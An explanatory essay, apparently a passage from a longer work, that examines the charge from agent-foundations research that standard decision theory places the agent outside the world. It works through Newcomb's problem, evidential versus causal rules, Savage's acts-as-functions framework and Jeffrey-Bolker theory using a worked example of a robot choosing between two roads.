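# Does standard decision theory place the agent outside the world?

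## What the charge says and four things it can mean

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its acts will lead to. Economists, statisticians and philosophers built most of it in the twentieth century, and researchers in artificial intelligence have since borrowed its mathematics for programs that act. Researchers in agent foundations, a younger and much smaller field, study what a rational agent is. Some of them charge that standard decision theory places the agent outside the world. They say the theory separates the agent, with its beliefs and wishes, from everything those beliefs are about. The agent picks an act and receives a result, but real people and robots are part of the world they act on.

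The best-known version of the charge comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their *Embedded Agents* (2018), the first in a series of online posts, compares two characters.

Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so he can think of it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which of these games he is playing, but he knows what each one would do with any given input. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

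Emmy is playing real life, so she has no function to feed inputs into, only an environment that contains her, and her choice is a fact about that environment. She will take only one of the acts she considers, so Demski and Garrabrant find it unclear what it means for her to "choose" an act that is better than the rest. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of it. She is also made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her, which is why she can think about and change herself.

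Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic*. In a model, a dualistic agent stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. An *embedded* agent, such as Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about and acts in. The *agent boundary* is the line a modeller draws between an agent and everything the agent has beliefs about or acts on. It is also called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the paper by Demski and Garrabrant that grew out of the posts, states the charge in its first sentence, which says that the usual models of rational choice present an agent that is "cleanly separated from its environment".

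They find dualistic assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational agency, not only in AIXI, the mathematical ideal of a learning agent that they use as a foil. Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, now describes it in much the same way. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist and compare it to a person playing a video game. Besides a new theory of choice, they want to know how an agent can model a world bigger than itself, trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and keep its own parts from working against it. Decision theory is the first problem on their list and the one that gives them and the philosophers the most to disagree about.

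### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

In standard decision theory, a *proposition* is anything that can be true or false and to which an agent can give a *probability*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how confident the agent is that it is true. *Utility* is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet with equal chances of yielding a utility of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5.

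The difficulty lies in deciding which probabilities to use. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam. If she is going to pass, she will have more fun by not studying, and the same holds if she is going to fail, so she concludes that studying is pointless. She has overlooked that studying changes her chance of passing. The usual repair is *conditional probability*, the probability of one proposition on the supposition that another is true:

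$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \,\&\, B)}{P(A)}$$

The fraction is undefined when $P(A)$ is zero, which causes much trouble for agents with beliefs about themselves. Suppose the student gives herself a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and 0.2 if she does not. Her utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without studying and −2 for failing without studying. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has −0.6, so she should study.

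Conditional probability measures evidence, though, which is not the same as influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Causal Decision Theory*, gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is a reason to expect heads on the second, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. The difference hardly matters for the student, because studying is both evidence of passing and a cause of it. The physicist William Newcomb invented a puzzle in which the difference matters a great deal, and Nozick (1969) introduced the puzzle to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

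In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing. In the textbook's version, the predictor scanned the agent's brain the night before.

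Suppose the agent is 95 percent confident that the forecast is right and cares only about money. The expected payoff is $950,000 conditional on one-boxing and $51,000 conditional on two-boxing. But the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one.

People who favour one-boxing point out that those who take one box nearly always get a million. Two-boxers answer that these people were lucky in the options they had and did not choose especially well among them. Business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but flying business class is not what made them rich. Two-boxers add that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever it contained. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a 2009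 survey of 931 philosophers in which 31.4 percent favoured two-boxing, 21.3 percent favoured one-boxing, and nearly half took neither side. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports no consensus in sight after more than fifty years of argument.

The two camps follow different rules. *Evidential decision theory* is the rule of ranking acts by expected utility conditional on the agent's performing them. Write $S_1, S_2, \dots$ for the states, the ways the world may be, and $u$ for the utility of an act together with a state. The evidential value of an act $A$ is

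$$V(A) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid A)\, u(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

*Causal decision theory* is the rule of ranking acts by what they would bring about, ignoring what they merely indicate. Its defenders have written it down in several ways. When the states are matters that the agent cannot influence, such as the contents of the opaque box, the causal value comes to

$$U(A) = \sum_i P(S_i)\, u(A \,\&\, S_i)$$

The only change is from $P(S_i \mid A)$ to $P(S_i)$. In Newcomb's problem that is enough to turn one-boxing into two-boxing.

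The predictor also needs only modest accuracy. With these payoffs, the evidential rule favours one-boxing once accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. Everitt and colleagues note that, more generally, a forecast slightly better than chance suffices when the stakes are high enough. Their examples are spouses who predict each other's faithfulness and employers who predict whether a worker will be honest. Forecasts of an artificial agent could be far better, since the predictor may have the agent's source code.

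### A robot and two roads

Suppose a robot must choose between a short road and a long one. The short road is worth 10 to it if dry and 0 if flooded. The long road is worth 6 either way. Last night a road manager read the robot's program, predicted which road it would take, and set the sluice that lets water onto the short road. The robot knows all this. It gives a flood a probability of 0.6 supposing it takes the short road, 0.1 supposing it takes the long road, and 0.3 overall.

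| The robot's choice | Worth if the short road is dry | Worth if the short road is flooded | Probability of flood given this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 10 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Long road | 6 | 6 | 0.1 |

Under the evidential rule, the short road is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4 and the long road is worth 6, so the robot takes the long road. Under the causal rule, the robot uses the overall probability of a flood, because its choice cannot change what the manager has already done. The short road is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, so the robot takes it.

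Unlike Newcomb's problem, this case has no option that is better whatever the manager has done, so a friend who could see the water would not always recommend the same road. The short road is the better bet exactly when the probability of a flood is below 0.4. The evidential figure is above 0.4 and the causal figure is below it, so the disagreement is only about which figure the robot should use.

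The three flood probabilities also determine the robot's probability $p$ that it will take the short road. Since $0.6p + 0.1(1-p)$ must equal 0.3, $p$ is 0.4. An *act credence* is the probability an agent gives to performing one of the acts it is choosing between. Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent can have act credences while it is deciding.

Both calculations start from the same table and the same probabilities. They share a *framework*, a way of representing what an agent believes and prefers, but use different *decision rules*, which select an act given those beliefs and preferences. "Decision theory" can mean the framework or the rule, and the charge can be aimed at either. If a rule is at fault, another rule may do better within the same framework, but changing the rule won't help if the framework can't express some fact about the agent.

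### The four readings

Even researchers who press the charge disagree about which theories it hits. Everitt and colleagues count Leonard Savage's theory of 1954, the classic framework for expected utility, as dualistic, and they count evidential and causal decision theory as the two main *non*-dualistic approaches. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, draw the line in another place. They put causal decision theory on the side of "decoupled" agents, which treat their own policies as separate from the world, and their embedded agents reason evidentially. Hutter is an author of both papers. There need be no contradiction here, because the words "separate from the world" can carry at least four different claims:

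- (a) The model has no propositions about the agent's own acts.
- (b) The agent receives outcomes as a ready-made function of its act.
- (c) The agent's choice is exempt from prediction and from prior causes.
- (d) The agent is larger than its world and knows all logical truths.

Reading (a) concerns what the agent can have beliefs about. A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI alignment, comes close to it: Pace and Noosphere89, in *Embedded Agency*, complain of a supposed separation between the agent and the things it has beliefs about. Applied to the robot, (a) means that "the short road is flooded" has a probability while "I take the short road" has none and serves only as the label of a row. The 0.6 in the table could not then be a conditional probability, since the definition divides by the probability of the act. It would have to be a number that somebody had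 written beside the row. Everitt and colleagues set up their dualistic case in this way, with a separate probability distribution $P_a$ over results for each act $a$. In their embedded model a single distribution covers a hidden state $s$ (here, how the manager has set the sluice), the act $a$ and the result $e$ together:

$$P(s \,\&\, a \,\&\, e) = P(s) \times P(a \mid s) \times P(e \mid s \,\&\, a)$$

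The middle factor is the agent's belief about its own act. An agent with such a belief can regard its act both as a means to something and as a sign of something. In their example, looking at cat pictures may be a means of procrastinating and also evidence that the air in the room is bad.

Reading (b) is about the step from acts to results. Much of decision theory and artificial intelligence comes down to computing $\arg\max_a f(a)$, which means finding the act $a$ for which some function $f$ is highest. Demski and Garrabrant object that this takes $f$ for granted. For the robot, $f(\text{long})$ is 6, but $f(\text{short})$ is 4 calculated one way and 7 calculated the other. The payoffs don't determine which value is right, because each is assigned to a pair of road and weather, not to a road alone. Everitt and colleagues say that Newcomb's problem likewise can't be stated properly in the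 dualistic form until someone specifies $P_a$, and that ordinary maximisation works once they have done so by either the evidential or the causal method. Demski and Garrabrant think that an agent reasoning about itself may get $f$ badly wrong, and their five-and-ten problem, in which a program takes five dollars instead of ten, is meant to show how. A model can fit (b) without fitting (c). For example, an engineer might have stored "short, 4; long, 6" in the robot's memory even if the manager had predicted the robot without error.

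Under reading (c), the question is whether anything outside the agent bears on, or carries information about, what it will do. Everitt and colleagues rule this out in their definition of dualism, under which only actions pass from the agent to the environment, which "has no other information about the agent". They consider this accurate for a program playing chess or Go, but it is false of the robot, because the manager has read its program. Something outside the agent can also carry such information without a predictor. Meulemans and colleagues are mostly interested in agents that resemble one another, such as two copies of one program playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each copy's choice is evidence about the other's.

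They object that causal decision theory evaluates a choice as an independent *intervention*. To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside a causal model, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. On this view, a robot that ranks the roads with the figure 0.3 is reasoning as if its choice did not depend on the program that the manager read. A causal decision theorist can reply that the robot believes the manager predicted it and has the 0.6 among its beliefs, but does not use that number to rank acts. So (c) has a strong form, on which the agent's beliefs leave out the prediction, and a weaker form, on which the beliefs include it but the decision rule does not use it to rank acts.

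Reading (d) covers Alexei's remaining advantages, his size and his command of logic. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an embedded agent cannot model its world in every detail, because the world includes the agent, and the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent. *Logical omniscience* is the assumption that an agent is certain of every logical truth, including what its own program will output. The standard mathematics builds in this assumption by giving every logical truth probability 1. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that such an agent, if it knows its own source code, should already know what it will do.

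What a given program does with a given input is a matter of logic, so a logically omniscient robot that knew its program and its input would have an act credence of 0 or 1 instead of 0.4. Its overall probability of a flood would be 0.6 or 0.1 instead of 0.3, and the probability of a flood conditional on taking the road it was certain not to take would be zero divided by zero. The numbers in the table therefore apply only to a robot that either has not seen the program the manager read or has not worked out what that program will do. This problem can arise only in a model where (a) is false, since logic can force the probability of "I take the short road" to 0 or 1 only if that proposition has a probability.

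## 1954: Savage's acts as functions from states to consequences

Everitt and colleagues count Leonard Savage's theory as dualistic. Savage published it in 1954 in *The Foundations of Statistics*, cited here in the revised edition (Savage, 1972). He asks what consistency requires of a person who has to choose without knowing how the world is. He compares his postulates to the rules of logic. He would use them mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency", and he concedes that people's behaviour often departs from them.

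### Worlds, states, consequences and acts

In Savage's vocabulary, a *world* is whatever object the person is concerned about. It can be as small as one egg or as large as the past, present and future of the universe. A *state* is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant, and an *event* is a set of states. If the world is a dozen eggs, each good or rotten, there are 4,096 states, and "exactly one egg is rotten" is an event containing twelve of them. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person. Savage adds that consequences might be called "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", which sounds much like the separation Demski and Garrabrant object to.

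In his main example, a cook making an omelet already has five good eggs in the bowl and must either use a sixth egg, which may be rotten, or waste it.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

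Savage sees no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequence in every state. He therefore identifies an act with its row of the table. An *act* is a function $f$ that attaches a consequence $f(s)$ to each state $s$. Breaking the egg into the bowl is the function that takes "good" to a six-egg omelet and "rotten" to five wasted eggs, and this definition includes nothing about the cook's hands or intentions.

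A cook who knew whether the egg was rotten might still not know what an act would lead to, for example because one rotten egg might or might not spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage handles this by enlarging the set of states. The egg is good or rotten, and one rotten egg would or would not spoil the omelet. Together these make four states, and each act has a definite consequence in each of them. He thinks this method always works. He similarly treats a sequence of choices, such as "break it into the bowl, and have toast if that goes wrong," as a single act.

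### From preferences to probabilities

Savage starts from a person's preferences among acts and derives probabilities and utilities from them. One of his seven postulates is that the preferences rank all acts in a single order, with ties allowed. Another comes from what he calls the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats were, so he should buy it even though he doesn't know who will win. In the formal version, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the choice between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are.

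Savage derives probabilities from choices between bets. Suppose someone holding a brown egg and a white egg will get a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. If he picks the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one. A further postulate requires that his choice not depend on the size of the prize. His choices between such bets rank events from less to more probable. To turn the ranking into numbers, Savage requires that the person be able to divide the world into events as improbable as anyone likes. A coin he firmly believes to be fair would make this possible, since long sequences of tosses divide the world into many equally probable events. Savage then derives utilities from preferences among gambles, using a method he takes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory.

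The result is a *representation theorem*. If a person's preferences satisfy the postulates, there is exactly one probability $P$ over events, and a utility $u$ over consequences, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The utility is unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. Writing $f \succeq g$ for "the person likes $f$ at least as much as $g$", the theorem gives

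$$f \succeq g \iff \sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

(The postulates in fact require infinitely many states, in which case an expectation replaces the sum.)

The probabilities in this formula belong to sets of states. An act is a function on states, so it has no probability. The weights $P(s)$ are the same for every act, as they are in the causal value but not in the evidential one.

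Savage's person is also logically omniscient. Savage says in a footnote that such a person can't be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that logic can decide, and he later notes that this person could state the ten-thousandth digit of π on demand. So the half of reading (d) about logical omniscience is true of the framework by design.

### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theorem requires a person to have preferences over many more acts than anyone could choose. The omelet table has two states and six different consequences, so there are 36 functions from states to consequences. The cook can perform only three of these but must rank all 36. Later writers call this the *rectangular field assumption*: every way of filling in a row of the table counts as an act, and the person has preferences among all of them.

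The robot's possible consequences are a quick trip (worth 10), a slow trip (worth 6) and getting stuck in the water (worth 0). With the two states "dry" and "flood", there are nine functions from states to consequences. The short road is the function that gives a quick trip if dry and a stuck robot if flooded, and the long road gives a slow trip in both states. The robot must also rank the function that gets it stuck if the short road is dry and gives it a quick trip if the road is flooded.

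*Constant acts*, which have the same consequence in every state, have attracted the most criticism. Taking the long road is one example. Savage uses constant acts to define preferences between consequences. A person prefers a swim to a walk if they prefer the act that yields a swim in every state to the act that yields a walk in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* that he needs a constant act for every consequence but never lists this among his postulates. In the omelet case, one such act makes a good six-egg omelet even when one of the six eggs is rotten. The cook can imagine this impossible act, but must also rank it alongside the real options. In another of their examples, the constant act for "arrived by plane at the planned time" must have that consequence even in the state where the flight is cancelled, which is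 impossible.

The problem gets worse when the modeller describes consequences carefully, as Savage wants. He imagines someone choosing between buying a bathing suit and a tennis racket before a picnic. The bathing suit is the better buy only if there will be water, so owning it has no fixed value. Savage therefore says that the consequence is something more specific, such as a refreshing swim with friends. That consequence has a fairly steady value, but it implies that there is water, and the constant act has to produce it even in states where there is none.

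The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* defends the rich set of acts as a theoretical idealisation, because imagining attitudes to far-fetched acts often helps in ranking realistic ones. Gaifman and Liu show that much of this set is unnecessary. For acts with finitely many possible consequences, they derive utilities for every consequence that some act could produce with positive probability, while assuming only two constant acts, which the person does not value equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* also mention a 2007 result by Bradley that avoids the rectangular field by adding structure to the set of things the agent has preferences about.

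But Gaifman and Liu still let the modeller form a new act by combining one act's consequences in some states with another's in the rest. Combining the robot's two roads this way gives an act that yields a quick trip if the short road is dry and a slow, safe trip if it is flooded. This option would be better than either road, but the robot can't take it because it can't see whether the short road is flooded.

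This shows where Savage's mathematics separates the agent from the world, though the separation isn't physical. Gaifman and Liu describe constant acts as a drawback Savage has to accept to make consequences completely independent of states. What happens to a robot on a road isn't independent of what happens in the world in this way, because being stuck in a flood is partly a fact about the flood.

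### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage didn't expect anyone to apply the theory to everything at once. Taken to its limit, the theory would have a person make only one decision, how to live their whole life, after considering every possible plan in every possible state of the world. Savage calls this ridiculous and says that even planning a picnic or playing chess this way is beyond human power. People instead consider a *small world*, which contains only the distinctions that matter for the choice at hand. The *grand world* contains every distinction.

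A state of a small world is an event in the grand world. "The brown egg is rotten" is a complete description if the brown egg is the whole world, but it covers 2,048 of the 4,096 states of the full dozen. Similarly, a consequence in the small world, such as owning a convertible, is an act with uncertain consequences in the grand world. Savage's character Jones can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. These look like three sure things, but the convertible is worth more if Jones arranges a long holiday somewhere warm, and any car is a mistake if illness in the family is about to cause a financial emergency.

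Savage worked out when a small world gives the right probabilities. Let $g$ and $h$ be two prizes in the small world, with $h$ the better one, and treat $h - g$ as the difference in utility between them, which may vary from one grand-world state to another. The small world then assigns to an event $B$ the probability

$$Q(B) = \frac{P(B)\; E(h - g \mid B)}{E(h - g)}$$

where $P$ is the grand-world probability and $E$ is the expectation. $Q$ equals $P$ if the difference between the prizes is worth the same on average whether or not $B$ obtains, but otherwise the two can come apart.

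Suppose the robot gives a flood a probability of 0.3, all its prizes are quantities of battery charge, and each unit of charge is worth twice as much to it in a flood. An engineer who inferred the robot's belief from its bets would get a probability of (0.3 × 2) / (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1), or about 0.46. Combining this number with the payoffs of the roads, the engineer would calculate 5.4 for the short road and 6 for the long one, and would wrongly expect a causal robot to take the long road. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he admitted that he had no practical test for it, and he left the choice of small worlds to judgment and experience.

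Small worlds weaken the other half of reading (d), since nobody needs a model of the whole universe to use the theory in practice. But somebody has to decide what goes into the smaller model, and the theory has no rule for that.

### The robot in Savage's framework

With the states "dry" and "flood" and a flood probability of 0.3, Savage's formula gives the same values as the causal calculation, 7 for the short road and 6 for the long one, so the robot takes the short road. The formula doesn't use the probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, and neither road is an event to condition on.

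A defender of Savage can reply that the modeller has chosen the states badly and that the framework is sound. A function from states to consequences is an abstract object, and using one doesn't commit anyone to a physical gap between an agent and its surroundings. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, describes Savage's acts as such functions. If you are about to eat a berry that may be a blueberry or a poisonous tutsan berry, your act is the function that takes the blueberry states to a pleasant outcome and the tutsan states to a less pleasant one. This is compatible with your being made of the same stuff as the berry. The states can describe the robot's body, its program and the manager who read the program. If the flood is correlated with the robot's choice, the modeller should describe the correlation in the states, as Savage told the cook to do with the question about rotten eggs.

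The method is easiest to see in an example with an undisputed answer. *Decision Theory* describes a man deciding whether to drink at a party before driving home. His states are "accident" and "no accident".

| Act | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | −100 | 1 |
| Don't drink | −101 | 0 |

Choosing to drink because it is better by one unit in each column repeats the mistake of the student who saw no point in studying. According to the entry, the problem is ill-formed, because in a well-formed problem the agent doesn't believe that its act can causally influence which state obtains. Savage's definitions of state and act don't include this condition, but his formula uses the same $P(s)$ for every act, which makes sense only if something like it holds. The man can repair his table by replacing the two states with conditional ones that his drinking doesn't affect, such as "an accident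 only if I drink" and "an accident whatever I do".

The same repair for the robot gives three states, and "flooded" refers to the short road throughout.

| State | Probability | Short road | Long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry whatever I do | 0.4 | 10 | 6 |
| Flooded whatever I do | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |
| Flooded only if I go short | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| **Expected utility** | | **4** | **6** |

If the robot goes short, it meets a flood in the last two states, with a total probability of 0.6. If it goes long, the short road is flooded only in the middle state, with a probability of 0.1. These are the original conditional probabilities, and the robot now takes the long road, as the evidential rule recommended. The short road would still score 4 if we added a fourth state, "flooded only if I go long", and adjusted the other probabilities to match.

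In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation also depends on how the states are chosen. If the states are the possible contents of the opaque box, Savage's formula favours two-boxing. If they are instead "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", and the first has a probability of 0.95 whatever the agent does, the formula gives the same figures as evidential decision theory and favours one-boxing.

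So the reply shows that Savage's formalism can represent a correlation between an agent's choice and its surroundings, but it doesn't settle which states to use. The manager set the sluice last night, so by the time the robot chooses, the short road is either flooded or dry. A causal decision theorist will say that "flooded only if I go short" is therefore false and give it a probability of 0. That leaves "dry whatever I do" at 0.7 and "flooded whatever I do" at 0.3, and the short road scores 7 again. An evidential decision theorist will say that the conditional describes how reliably the manager's setting matches the robot's choice, and will keep the 0.5. This dispute didn't arise for the driver, because drinking causes accidents. For the robot, we have to decide whether "independent of the act" means that the act doesn't cause the state or that it carries no information about the state,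 and Savage's postulates don't determine which.

The three-state table also differs from the enlargement Savage recommended to the cook. For Savage, a larger world keeps every distinction in the smaller one and adds more. The cook's four states do this, since each still specifies whether the egg is good or rotten. In the robot's new table, the state "flooded only if I go short" does not specify whether the road is flooded. A world that kept both sets of distinctions would contain a state in which the road is flooded and is flooded only if the robot goes short. The robot goes short in that state, so the state already determines its act.

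This shows what is right in reading (a). In the three-state model, "the short road is flooded" isn't an event, because in one of the states it depends on what the robot does. Calculating the robot's overall flood probability of 0.3 also requires its act credence of 0.4, which Savage's framework has no place for. The modeller can therefore treat the flood as an event or keep the correlation, but not both.

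Savage's list of worlds goes up to the complete history of the universe, which would presumably include which road the robot takes. But if a state can include "I go short", then the long road, which is a function on *all* the states, needs a consequence in a state where the robot goes short. The same problem arises if the states include a full description of the robot's program and its input, and the program is deterministic, because the two together determine the road. The mathematics still works, since the framework already ranks acts that nobody could perform, and a long trip by a robot that goes short would be one more of them. However, the consequence assigned to that act in that state would not describe anything that could happen.

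In 2025 a reader commented on a forum post which had complained that Savage's agent can't have beliefs about its own acts. The reader answered that it can, if we use the words "state", "act" and "consequence" loosely. On this reading, an act is whatever the agent's preferences rank, a state is whatever combines with an act to give a consequence, and a consequence can be anything. States needn't be literal states of the world, and acts needn't be separate, outward pieces of behaviour.

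This is correct as mathematics. The states can be "the robot goes short" and "the robot goes long", and the acts can be side bets on which it will be. The robot's preferences among the bets then yield a probability for "I go short", by the same method Savage used for the eggs. But in this model the robot is choosing a bet, and the choice of road has become part of the world. The bets have no probabilities. The modeller could make them states too, but then the acts would have to be something else. Redefining the states and acts lets the modeller move the agent boundary to wherever it does the least harm, but the options the agent is choosing between still have no probabilities.

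Having no probability for the decision matters little to a statistician choosing a sample size, but it matters more to someone studying deliberation itself. Schwarz prefers Richard Jeffrey's framework, in which acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, partly because without logical and probabilistic connections among them it is hard to model how an agent's beliefs change as it makes up its mind. Schwarz also cites James Joyce's 1999 argument that it is hard to give a satisfactory account of Newcomb's problem without such connections. The side-by-side tables partly support this, since Savage's framework can reproduce either answer to Newcomb's problem, but the two sides' disagreement about which states to use takes place outside the framework.

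Reading (b) needs more qualification. The outcome of a Savage act also depends on the state, and the agent can have any degree of uncertainty about the state. So the crude version of (b), on which each act comes with a known result, is false of Savage. But the agent can't be wrong about the consequence of an act given a state, because the act is defined by its consequence in each state. Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent that misjudges what its own acts would lead to. Savage would have the modeller treat the possible mistakes as further states, which is often good advice. But somebody must then decide what "flooded only if I go short" means before the robot starts to calculate, and the robot's choice of road depends on that decision.

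## 1965 to 1967: Jeffrey and Bolker make acts part of the world

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replaced Savage's three kinds of object with propositions. "The short road is flooded", "I take the short road" and "I have a quick trip" all belong to one collection, and the agent has a probability and a *desirability* (Jeffrey's word for utility) for each. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem that connects this system to preferences. He had written a Harvard dissertation on functions that resemble one measure divided by another, and he presented the result to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967).

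Jeffrey (1974), in *Frameworks for preference*, explained how this approach differs from Savage's. Savage's agent ranks functions from states to consequences, while Jeffrey's and Bolker's agent ranks propositions, which are roughly sets of possible states of nature. The agent is a part of nature, "and his acts are thus ingredients in states of nature". Schwarz quotes this remark from a 1992 reprint, but Jeffrey wrote it in 1974 about a compromise by Balch and Fishburn, whose agent ranks pairs of acts and events. Jeffrey praised them for dropping Savage's separate set of consequences but complained that they still treated man and nature "dualistically". Demski and Garrabrant used almost the same word 44 years later, so a decision theorist had made this charge against Savage before agent foundations existed.

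### Acts as sets of possible worlds

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be, and we can treat a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. Jeffrey's propositions form a *Boolean algebra*, which means that if $A$ and $B$ are in the collection, so are "not $A$" and "$A$ or $B$".

Jeffrey's later chapter *Decision* reaches this picture through an example about money. Someone who could gain $1,000 by working or by stealing might care which. The modeller can then split each state in which the person gets the money into one where they worked for it and one where they stole it. Each point in the resulting space includes the person's choice as well as a state of the rest of nature. Jeffrey calls this a naturalistic view of the decision-maker.

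A state that included "I go short" caused trouble in Savage's framework, where the long road needed a consequence even in that state. In Jeffrey's framework, taking the long road is just the set of worlds in which the robot goes long. The robot's probabilities from earlier, including its act credence of 0.4 for the short road, fit into one table:

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
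| I go short and the short road is flooded | 0.24 | 0 |
| I go short and the short road is dry | 0.16 | 10 |
| I go long and the short road is flooded | 0.06 | 6 |
| I go long and the short road is dry | 0.54 | 6 |

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. If $A_1, A_2, \dots$ are mutually exclusive ways for $A$ to be true, and between them cover every way, then

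$$\mathrm{des}(A) = \sum_i P(A_i \mid A)\,\mathrm{des}(A_i)$$

For the short road this gives (0.24 × 0 + 0.16 × 10) / 0.40 = 4, and for the long road it gives 6. If the robot chooses the act with the higher desirability, it follows the evidential rule and takes the long road. The 0.6 chance of a flood on the short road no longer has to be specified separately, because it is 0.24 divided by 0.40.

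The same formula applies to things the robot can't choose. "The short road is dry" has a desirability of about 6.9, and "the short road is flooded" has 1.2. Jeffrey points out that you can prefer a sunny day to a rainy one while knowing you can't affect the weather.

The modeller also doesn't need to find states that are independent of the acts. The man deciding whether to drink before driving had to replace "accident" and "no accident" with more complicated states to get a sensible answer from Savage's formula. With Jeffrey's formula he can keep the original two. If he gives an accident a probability of 0.3 after drinking and 0.01 otherwise, drinking has a value of about −29 and not drinking about −1. Drinking is still one unit better in each state, but the formula weights the states differently for each act.

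Jeffrey's theory also has no final consequences. One of Savage's examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, answers that a swimmer might get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might drown. How much you want the swim therefore depends on how likely you think cramp is, and how much you mind cramp depends on how likely you think drowning is. Bolker's version of the theory makes this true in general by assuming that the algebra is *atomless*, meaning that any proposition other than a contradiction can be made more specific. The desirability of what happens still depends partly on the agent's beliefs, however finely the agent describes it.

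### From preferences to two measures

Like Savage, Bolker starts with preferences and derives numbers from them. He assumes that the agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except the contradiction, and that the ranking is continuous in a technical sense. Two further axioms distinguish his theory.

Under *averaging*, if $A$ and $B$ can't both be true and the agent prefers $A$ to $B$, then "$A$ or $B$" must rank between them. The robot assigns a desirability of 6 to "I go long" and 4 to "I go short". "I go long or I go short" then has a desirability of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2, where the weights 0.6 and 0.4 are the robot's act credences. Savage could not have done this calculation, because his acts have no probabilities.

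*Impartiality* lets us compare probabilities without bets. Suppose a parcel is on its way to you. You would be equally happy with a red scarf or a blue one, and you would much rather have either than an unpaid bill. If you think the red scarf is more likely than the blue one, you will prefer the news "it is the red scarf or the bill" to "it is the blue scarf or the bill", because the first is better evidence that you are getting a scarf. If you are indifferent between these two pieces of news, you must think the scarves equally likely. The axiom requires you to remain indifferent when the bill is replaced by anything else that excludes both scarves.

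Broome finds it unsatisfactory that the impartiality axiom makes sense only to someone who already has expected utility in mind, though he thinks the same is true of Savage's postulate that the size of the prize doesn't matter. In *The Logic of Decision*, the notes for a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) compares impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Without it, averaging still gives a well-behaved ranking, but the ranking need not come from one probability and one desirability function.

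With both axioms, Bolker's theorem gives a probability $P$ and a second measure $\nu$, which can be negative, such that

$$A \succeq B \iff \frac{\nu(A)}{P(A)} \ge \frac{\nu(B)}{P(B)}$$

The desirability of $A$ is $\nu(A)/P(A)$, so $\nu$ is desirability multiplied by probability. Both $\nu$ and $P$ add across mutually exclusive propositions, so the desirability of their disjunction is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability. For the robot, $\nu$ is 1.6 for going short and 3.6 for going long. These add to 5.2 for taking one road or the other, which has probability 1.

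### Prospects the agent thinks impossible

Savage's agent must rank acts that nobody could perform. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask a person for preferences about "events or lotteries he feels cannot occur", and added that the objection could equally be named after Jeffrey. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) quotes the passage.

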